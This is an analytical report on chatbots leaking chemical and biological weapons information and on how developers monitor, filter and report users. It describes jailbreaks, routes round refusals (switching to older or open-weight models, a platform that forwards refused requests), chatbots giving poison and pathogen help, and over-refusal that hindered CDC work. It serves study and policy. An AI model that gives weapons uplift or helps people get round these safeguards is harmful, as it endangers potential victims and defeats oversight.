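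The number of answers this bad is unknown. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, reported that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got the same level of detail, and that the exact number of cases is not public. "Hundreds" therefore refers to the people who asked, and anywhere from a handful to most of them could have got a dangerous answer. CybersecAsia's article opens by saying that hundreds of users asked and that the chatbot gave "detailed, workable answers", which could easily lead a reader to think that they all got such answers.

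이 writes that nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing a crime or testing how the chatbot would respond. The most disturbing case appears in Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the Journal's report. A user asked how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, and ChatGPT gave a thorough answer. The user then reportedly said they wanted to kill their parents. A filter could not have used this later threat to block the instructions, but the request for ricin should have been enough by itself.

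OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the police. Its account-level checks found these users, but the known cases include only people OpenAI caught.

None of these accounts explains why the safeguards let the answers through. One possible reason is that most of the questions were about poisons, where OpenAI's published restrictions may have been weakest. Its "high risk dual use" category for ChatGPT agent left out poisons at the time, so the monitor might have blocked practical help with one only if it recognised the help as weaponization. This explanation assumes that the same rules applied to the rest of ChatGPT that summer. OpenAI's later restrictions cover work on toxins.

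Another possible cause is pressure to refuse less. The Decoder reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because this could block health researchers. Digi.no reports one such case, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Anthropic's Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen". But a company can let its model answer such questions and still have it refuse to explain how to make ricin. Nothing in these accounts shows that the executives' instruction caused any of the dangerous answers.

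OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. The suspensions support its claim that it can identify users, but in the worst cases it disrupted them only after the model had answered. OpenAI has reportedly strengthened the relevant safeguards since then.

### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's risk rating?

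According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Journal said that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but that OpenAI still lowered the rating that autumn.

OpenAI's public documents don't show such a change. In August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said OpenAI would treat gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in the GPT-5 system, as High for biology and chemistry. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI called this a precaution. On 12 November, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) said OpenAI was "continuing to treat" the next version as High, with the same safeguards. Six days later, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gave a coding model the same rating, "like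 other recent models".

The Journal's sources could still be right if OpenAI decided privately that GPT-5 was less dangerous than it had feared but kept the public rating and the safeguards. The company could also have lowered the rating briefly and restored it by mid-November, although the word "continuing" makes this less likely.

A third possibility is that the dispute concerns different models. When someone typed a question into ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent it either to a fast model or to the slower gpt-5-thinking, partly based on the question's complexity. OpenAI's announcement of the High rating named only gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to be treated as High both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. This suggests that the earlier fast models had a lower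 rating in at least one of those areas. But the November addendum, which covers both a fast and a slow model, rates "GPT-5.1" High in biology and chemistry without distinguishing between them.

If a lower rating gave the fast model weaker protection in summer 2025, the router could have sent it a dangerous question that looked simple. The available accounts don't identify the model that gave the leaked answers. OpenAI has since closed this possible gap for newer models. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

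### What scientists got chatbots to write

In April 2026, The New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists gave the newspaper. The Star republished it as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Most of the people asking the questions were biosecurity experts who wanted to see what information they could get from the models. The conversations covered several stages of an attack, including ways to avoid detection. The Times left out details that might help an attacker.

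David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in summer 2025. It described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. He told the Times that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company, which he couldn't name because of a confidentiality agreement, added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Because the chatbot hadn't been released, his test doesn't show what the public could get from it.

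Other conversations involved products that were already available:

- **Google.** A scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool for instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It produced 8,000 words. The scientist said the answer was partly inaccurate but could still have given someone with malicious intent significant help.
- **OpenAI.** ChatGPT told Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that it would not model how biological material spreads through the air, because the result would be "too easy to repurpose for harm". It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city.
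- **Anthropic.** Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin meant for an animal pest. He thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily.

All three companies told the Times that the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the pandemic virus. It said its biology experts had found that Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model contained public information and were not harmful. OpenAI said the pollen example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

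Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. She also said Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals in biology out of caution.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable about pollen, since a map of drifting pollen is far from a weapon. It matters more that ChatGPT's refusal training led it to explain the risk correctly but did not stop it from going against its own warning later in the conversation.

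Times reporters also asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops. It refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic later used this kind of switch much more widely with Fable 5. Sanderford said the switch was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That is often true, but an older model may also lack a restriction that the company added later. In this case, Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters specifically so that it would refuse to discuss this threat.

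These transcripts show that the models sometimes gave answers their developers would rather have withheld, but not how often this happens, because the scientists chose which conversations to share. The scientists also had training that most users lack. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity read the transcripts.

### The NBC News tests and what has changed since

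In October 2025, NBC News tried a jailbreak on four OpenAI models and got several of them to give instructions for explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents, according to Nasni Consultants' *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (2025). *ChatGPT safeguards can be hacked to access bioweapons instructions* (2025) names the models as o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, oss-20b and oss-120b and calls them OpenAI's most advanced. That is overstated, because two of them were smaller models and the main GPT-5 model is not on the list. Smaller models still matter to ordinary users, though, because the GPT-5 system switched people to a mini model when they reached their usage limit.

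These results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had already introduced a successor to o4-mini in August 2025, two months before NBC published its tests, and has since released several successors to the GPT-5 family, most recently GPT-6.2. The two oss models are an exception because they are open-weight, so people who downloaded them can keep using them even after OpenAI releases newer models.

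A more recent test better reflects OpenAI's current safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused all requests for help with evading screening. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

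The early version shows how much a product can depend on its filters. If the classifiers had missed one of those requests, the model would probably have answered it. SecureBio found the weakness, and OpenAI corrected it before the public could use the model. But the result covers only one type of request, and the test lasted less than three weeks.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has had the same problem as OpenAI. In September 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that Moonshot was reviewing two of its Kimi models after security researchers got them to explain how to make biological weapons.

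### A suspected ricin plot in India

When journalists and scientists ask a model for information about chemical or biological weapons, they are usually testing it. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat say that one man asked for such information while preparing an attack.

Police accuse the suspect, a 35-year-old doctor, of trying to produce ricin for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment by Indago Technologies that describes two younger accomplices and a makeshift laboratory in the doctor's apartment. According to the assessment, the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and suppliers. The Times dates the arrest to August, while Alexe writes that the state's Anti-Terrorism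 Squad uncovered the plot in November 2025.

Investigators concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated or weaponised any ricin. Neither account reports a conviction, so the alleged plot and his use of chatbots remain claims by the authorities.

Even if those claims are true, they don't show that a chatbot made the plot more dangerous. The doctor already had medical training and was also using search engines. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had sought information already available online. Google said it didn't have enough information to comment. To measure the chatbots' contribution, investigators would need to compare the models' answers with what he already knew and what he found through search engines.

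If the police are right about this case, at least one person used a chatbot as part of a real attempt to make a poison. Some of the people whose questions the Journal reported may only have been testing the system, but the case makes it less likely that all of them were.

### How much would the answers have helped?

The table separates the three questions for several of these cases.

| Case | Did the model answer? | Was the answer correct? | Would it help someone act? |
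|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in the Journal's report | Yes, in detail for some | Reviewers judged some answers accurate | Reviewers reportedly thought some could; the accounts describe no resulting attack |
| Pandemic virus request to Google's tool | Yes | Not entirely | The scientist thought so; Google disagreed |
| Claude's toxin recipe | Yes | No laboratory test reported | Esvelt thought it could; Anthropic disagreed |
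| Indian ricin suspect | He allegedly sought advice; the replies are not public | Unknown | Unknown; he had not isolated ricin |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, argues that the chatbots' answers were accurate and accessible enough for users to carry out harmful acts. The entry classifies the case as an incident in which AI directly or indirectly caused harm, but it doesn't identify anyone who was hurt.

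People who doubt that the leaks were very serious argue that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compares a virus to a Swiss watch and asks whether an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports him to some extent. The history of ricin also supports the argument. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced crude, impure material.

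Pearl adds that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He says most of the help chatbots have allegedly given attackers so far has been general advice and encouragement. But his main example is a terrorist group that asked for advice about motorcycles, which is weak evidence of how dangerous a detailed answer on poisons would be.

Those who see a serious danger worry mainly about people with some training. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the Times transcripts, said that experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Logistical advice could therefore help them even if it taught them no new biology. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, told the Journal that a terrorist group with specialists and resources could use AI to analyse failed experiments and improve its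 next attempt. A book can't do this, because it contains no information about the group's own experiments. The Times also cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work.

In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of causing mass death, and it gave accurate instructions, including what to buy. He put the unassembled biological parts into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. The demonstration showed that the instructions could lead to real materials. But Esvelt was a genetic engineer at a leading university, and he deliberately stopped before assembling anything.

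The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Palacios doubts that an amateur could build a virus, but like the other side, he worries about experienced people using AI.

Even if the information was already public, as the companies argued, a chatbot could still provide uplift by selecting facts, putting them in order and adapting them to the user's situation. Alexe tested this on a smaller scale with the chatbot DeepAI, which gave her information about a virus. The information broadly matched the scientific literature and wasn't a usable set of instructions, but she thought it could still be meaningful to someone with training and a laboratory.

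The questions in the Journal's report seem unlikely to have led to harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework addresses, since most of them were about substances that don't spread from person to person. But poisoning a relative takes far less material and skill than a mass attack, so even an answer that added only a little to existing sources could matter. The most plausible harm from these leaks is therefore probably the poisoning of one person or a few people, which the companies' catastrophe thresholds were not designed to measure.

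The argument is hard to settle with better evidence, because testing whether dangerous instructions work would mean carrying out at least part of them, and publishing the transcripts could help an attacker. However, the companies could give a random sample of harmful answers to independent experts in confidence, then publish how many were accurate and how many added something that an ordinary search would not find. The Journal's reviewers appear to have done part of this, but the public has only a two-word verdict on "some" of the exchanges.

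## Which models and developers does this monitoring miss?

Most public information about this monitoring comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone they block can try another company's chatbot, or download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

### What Google and xAI publish

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two thresholds for CBRN misuse. A model reaches the upper one if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google added the lower one in April 2026 to cover attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. A single poisoning would probably still fall below the lower threshold.

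When a model reaches either threshold, Google develops safeguards that "may include" monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching and user verification, wording that lets Google choose among them for each model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers safeguards that run while the model is in use, account enforcement after launch, and trusted access. It has about ten pages on CBRN assessment and less than one on monitoring and account enforcement. Google uses automated systems and human review to detect misuse of its consumer products, according to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

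Outsiders have seen one of Google's filters take effect. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 542 prompts written by experts with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. During the three months SecureBio was finishing the test, Google introduced refusals in its API, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, with no loss of harmless answers. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less over the same period. A company's description of its safeguards can evidently go out of date within months, so one-off tests aren't enough.

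xAI, which makes the Grok models, lists three safeguards in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026): safety training, standing instructions to the model, and classifiers for CBRN topics. Heightened safeguards apply when a user's prompts "demonstrate intent" to develop or use such weapons. This would be a weak trigger by itself, since none of the five scientists in Anthropic's misuse report said they wanted a weapon.

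In practice, Grok refuses more than that. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model refused 90.7% of the most serious dual-use biology questions in an internal test, even though the questions weren't malicious. The model also refused every dangerous request in xAI's biology and chemistry test sets. A perfect score is encouraging, but it usually means the test has become too easy to reveal the remaining mistakes.

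Grok 4.6 has filters for biological and chemical weapons on only "some deployment surfaces", so some ways of using the model lack them. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that refusals came mainly from the model itself rather than from input classifiers or system flags. The version LatchBio tested scored better than any other model on a measure that rewards both refusing disguised attacks and helping with routine research. However, if the model fails to recognize a harmful request, there may be little else to block the answer.

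The table compares what four developers of closed models have described.

| Developer | Filters | Account enforcement | Telling the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning monitor | Human review, restrictions and bans | May notify police in extreme cases |
| Anthropic | Classifiers, with a fallback to a weaker model on Fable | Investigations and bans | Has shared findings with governments |
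| Google | Safeguards while the model is in use | Monitoring and account moderation | Aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety |
| xAI | Classifiers for CBRN topics, on some surfaces | May revoke access during a critical incident | Sends incident reports where the law requires them |

The last column covers rather different things. Google's commitment concerns dangerous models, while OpenAI's concerns dangerous users.

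*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of the same four developers, was much more critical of Google and xAI than of the other two. It said Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked. Both companies have published more since then, but OpenAI's 2025 figures for recall and precision are still more useful than a general description of a filter.

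Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't tell from membership how any of them would treat a suspicious biology question. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, so they might not receive warnings about new jailbreaks through the Forum. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found "significant disparities" in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

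### Why nobody can watch a downloaded model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When someone copies them and runs the model on their own hardware, their questions never reach the developer, so it has no conversations to scan and no account to ban. It can't add a filter later, and if it releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one. The copy keeps the refusals the developer trained into the model, but users can remove them.

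The developer can still monitor people who use the model through its own website, and a cloud company that offers the model as a service can monitor its own customers. This monitoring helps most with the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. But the developer normally can't monitor someone who rents that hardware and installs the model themselves, any more than it can monitor someone running the model at home.

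Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguard. It still does not rule out releasing a model that has reached a threshold, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### How close are the open models?

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. SecureBio estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by around four months.

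The gap may be smaller in science than in other subjects. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with an error of about three points. On a software test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Olympiad problems are a poor measure of how well a model can help in a laboratory, but a user who mainly wants scientific explanations would lose less by switching to GLM-5.2 than the overall gap suggests.

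Closed models also did very well on more relevant biology tests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off before the model's release in April 2026. The model matched or beat the leading open and closed models on expert-level biology questions and exceeded every human expert's score. The results were less conclusive on tests that required the model to carry out tasks as an agent.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

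The US models had their usual filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its website. This fairly shows what an attacker could get from each model, but not how Z.ai's own service would respond. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't test versions modified to stop refusing.

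GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is consistent with CAISI's result, since a model can refuse some openly sensitive questions and still help with every task that looks like research. SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks.

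The problem extends well beyond Z.ai. SecureBio tested 52 models from 10 developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, but no open-weight model refused even half. SecureBio had not yet tested resistance to jailbreaks and did not score the quality of the answers. Neither its prompts nor CAISI's safeguard tests covered chemistry, so there is much less evidence on how these models handle questions about chemical weapons.

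### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can't monitor a downloaded model, so the main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by removing hazardous documents from its training data. The model should then contain less of that knowledge, whereas refusal training teaches a model not to share the knowledge it has.

The best-known public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They built a filter that searched documents for suspicious terms and passed the matches to a classifier to judge. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and compared them. For safety, they measured "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but less dangerous.

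Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of this material and left their performance on unrelated subjects about the same. To test whether someone could put the knowledge back, the researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

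These results are promising, but they have several limits:

- The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes them far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from the ordinary biology it has learned.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation or let the model search for it. Filtering therefore offers less protection in products that browse the web.
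- Lack of proxy knowledge is only indirect evidence that a model couldn't help with a weapon.

Filtering training data also creates a problem for legitimate scientists. A company can relax a classifier for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but it can't easily give the laboratory knowledge that the model never learned, and would probably need to train a second version. Filtering can't change models that people have already downloaded.

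OpenAI has used this approach for its own open-weight models. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had first used for GPT-4o. NBC News later included these two oss models in its jailbreak tests. A successful jailbreak shows only that a model will answer, so NBC's results are weak evidence of how much knowledge the filters removed.

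Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to do this but were "incredibly secretive" about their training data. If they published how much they removed and what difference it made, smaller developers could copy the methods that worked, though developers who don't see the risk as their problem would still have little reason to try.

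### Lighter safeguards from the same company

A user blocked by one model may be able to switch to a less protected one from the same developer. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the baseline, ASL-2. More recently, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna an older generation of safeguards than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found that many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller.

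Lighter safeguards are reasonable for a model that is too weak to help much. But two weak models helped the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report design a study, so developers should keep checking whether those safeguards are still enough.

### Do blocked users simply go elsewhere?

Some people argue that careful companies achieve little by monitoring, because anyone they turn away can use a less careful company's model. SecureBio makes a version of this argument, writing that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Google similarly says that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

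Anthropic has seen this kind of switching on the covert platform, which sent requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. But the same case is evidence against the argument, because the platform's operator worked to regain access to Claude after the bans even though open-weight models were already available. The bird flu researcher hid their location to use models that Anthropic considers weak. These users, at least, evidently found the alternatives worse or less convenient.

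Many less skilled users may never look for an alternative to popular chatbots. The people in the Wall Street Journal's report took their questions about poisons to ChatGPT, the best-known one. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal, and running a large open-weight model takes some effort and expertise. Safeguards on a few popular products could therefore prevent some poisonings even if every expert knew how to bypass them.

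The capability gap between open and closed models is a weaker defence against trained people. It helps only while open models fall short of what an attacker needs. For basic questions about poisons, open models may have been good enough for years.

If open models are four to six months behind in advanced biology, they would match Fable 5's June 2026 abilities in that field between October and December. Given Anthropic's warning about the uplift Fable 5 could provide, the time before open models pose a similar risk may already be running out. The estimate is rough because both figures describe general ability, and open models could be further behind in laboratory biology. Even a few months' delay would help if governments and laboratory suppliers used it to strengthen their own checks.

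Google's framework shows how displacement could also weaken careful companies' safeguards. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what rival models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a similarly capable model has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. This is logical for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

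Monitoring also produces evidence, even when a block fails to stop the work. If the chikungunya researchers had used only a downloaded model, no AI company would have known about their project. Developers therefore have a reason not to block or ban users too readily in ambiguous cases, because they can't see what a user does after switching to an open-weight model. This reason is much weaker when a request is clearly for a weapon, since the answer itself could do the harm.

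## When do developers tell the authorities about a user?

A developer can ban someone who asks how to make a poison, but it can't question them, search their home or find out whether they have bought any ingredients. The police can do these things, but they usually learn about the conversation only if the developer decides to report it, which is called a referral.

### What triggers a referral

In an April 2026 post, OpenAI said it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a reviewer finds signs of serious real-world harm in a flagged account, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The post mentions no outside body with a say in the decision.

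OpenAI's post doesn't define "imminent" or "credible", or list what the company gives the police. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means or timing.

The word "imminent" suits a shooting better than a chemical or biological weapons project, which could take months. A user could be very dangerous long before an attack is close. If reviewers read the word strictly, they would have to wait until the project was nearly finished, and by then the user might have stopped asking questions. OpenAI may well read it more loosely in such cases, but the post doesn't include a separate test for slow projects.

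Anthropic has described its approach mainly through examples. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 misuse report that if malicious users always made their purpose obvious, it would report them to the relevant authorities. It has also shared information about cases that were far from obvious. It gave governments its findings on the covert platform behind the chikungunya research, although it didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. It also told public-sector partners about a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write rocket guidance software and had test-fired a rocket.

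Anthropic doesn't name the governments it told about the chikungunya platform, or say whether it gave them users' names and conversations or only a summary. For the other four biology cases, Anthropic mentions bans but no specific report to a government. It says that in its investigations generally, it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

Anthropic therefore seems to need less evidence to share its findings on a suspicious network than OpenAI needs to refer a person to the police. The difference is reasonable because an intelligence agency can add a report about a network to what it already knows without acting immediately, while police who receive a name and a threat may have to go to the person's home.

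Google's policy on government requests for user information covers its services as a whole. Under this policy, Google may provide information, but does not commit to doing so, if it reasonably believes that this could prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Google's examples include bomb threats and school shootings.

The wording is probably similar partly because of US law, which restricts what many communications services can disclose about their users' messages. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and a company that stays close to that exception takes less legal risk.

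### The users OpenAI banned but did not report

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's report on poisons and biological weapons but did not notify the authorities. According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such queries when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. If the company applied that rule, it must have decided that none of these users' queries posed such a danger.

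OpenAI was probably right not to report most of them. Asking about a poison isn't normally a crime, and many of these people may have been curious or testing the chatbot. If OpenAI had reported hundreds of people around the world, police would have received a lot of names with little evidence that anyone was planning anything.

The case of the user who asked how to make ricin, and then reportedly wanted to kill their parents, is much harder to explain. The user had named both the victims and the means. The accounts mention no date for an attack, and the threat may have been a joke or an outburst of anger. But a company can't easily tell a joke from a plan by reading a chat, and a police officer can visit the family and ask. An unnecessary visit would be unpleasant for the family, but two people could die if the company did nothing about a real plan.

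Based on the reported facts, OpenAI should have referred this user to the authorities. But the public accounts are second-hand, and the reviewers may have seen something in the conversation that made the threat less believable.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A mass shooting in Canada has revealed much more about how OpenAI makes these decisions. The company had faced the same choice of whether to only ban a user or also tell the police, though the case did not involve chemical or biological weapons.

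On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher's aide at her former school, according to a Globe and Mail article quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*.

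OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, an automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. Some of the reviewers wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Edelson, a law firm, has sued OpenAI and so has an interest in presenting the decision as deliberate.

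O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the information to the police.

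The letter said that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the revised criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised:

- a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- regular reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence

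When the letter came out, Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* noted that it was unclear whether the changes would apply outside Canada. The standard OpenAI published in April isn't limited to any country.

The April wording of the standard is almost the same as the earlier version, which Edelson quotes as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The change is in how much evidence reviewers need to conclude that such a risk exists. Readers can learn little from the published wording about whom OpenAI will report, because the detailed criteria are private.

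OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the shooter is also less informative than it seems, because the company wrote it after learning what the shooter did. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts meet the revised criteria, and how many of those users the police find to be harmless. No one can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, since the police might have found nothing they could act on.

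British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, accused the company of refusing to give the provincial government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Such a refusal wouldn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's promise to cooperate with the police, because a company can cooperate with the police force investigating a shooting while withholding the same records from the provincial government.

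### What Canada has proposed

After the shooting, two AI policy experts told the Globe and Mail that Canada's planned online harms law should cover chatbots and include a framework for reporting credible threats. In September, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reported that Attorney General Sharma had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

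The federal government had taken a milder approach in June, when it introduced the bill described in Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would require chatbot companies to publish "digital safety plans" with information about any reporting of users to the police, but would not require them to report anyone. Under a clause quoted by the Canadian law professor Geist (2026), a company would have to disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious bodily harm. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the plans must include data on how often the company notifies the police about such risks.

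The words "if any" mean that a company with no referral process could comply by disclosing that it has none, though embarrassment might lead it to adopt one. According to *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, by GALA, an international group of advertising lawyers, the bill would also let a new regulator issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. This might give companies a common standard even without a legal duty to report.

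The clause on police notifications would cover someone planning to use ricin as well as someone planning to use a gun. It is much less suited to a long-running research project, because the company may have no reason to think the scientist will hurt anyone. The published totals also wouldn't show how many notifications concerned chemical or biological weapons unless the regulator asked for a breakdown.

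The bill isn't law yet. As of 5 December 2026, the parliamentary committee examining it had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### How reporting duties work in other fields

Governments already require some businesses to report suspicious material or customers. The rules differ in how much judgement they demand.

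| Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US online providers | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | As soon as reasonably possible | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit |
| US banks | A transaction, generally of $5,000 or more, that the bank suspects involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose | 30 days after detection, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | The Treasury's financial crimes unit |
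| EU sellers of explosives precursors, the chemicals from which people can make explosives | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a buyer wants to make explosives illegally | 24 hours after the seller decides that the transaction is suspicious | A national contact point |

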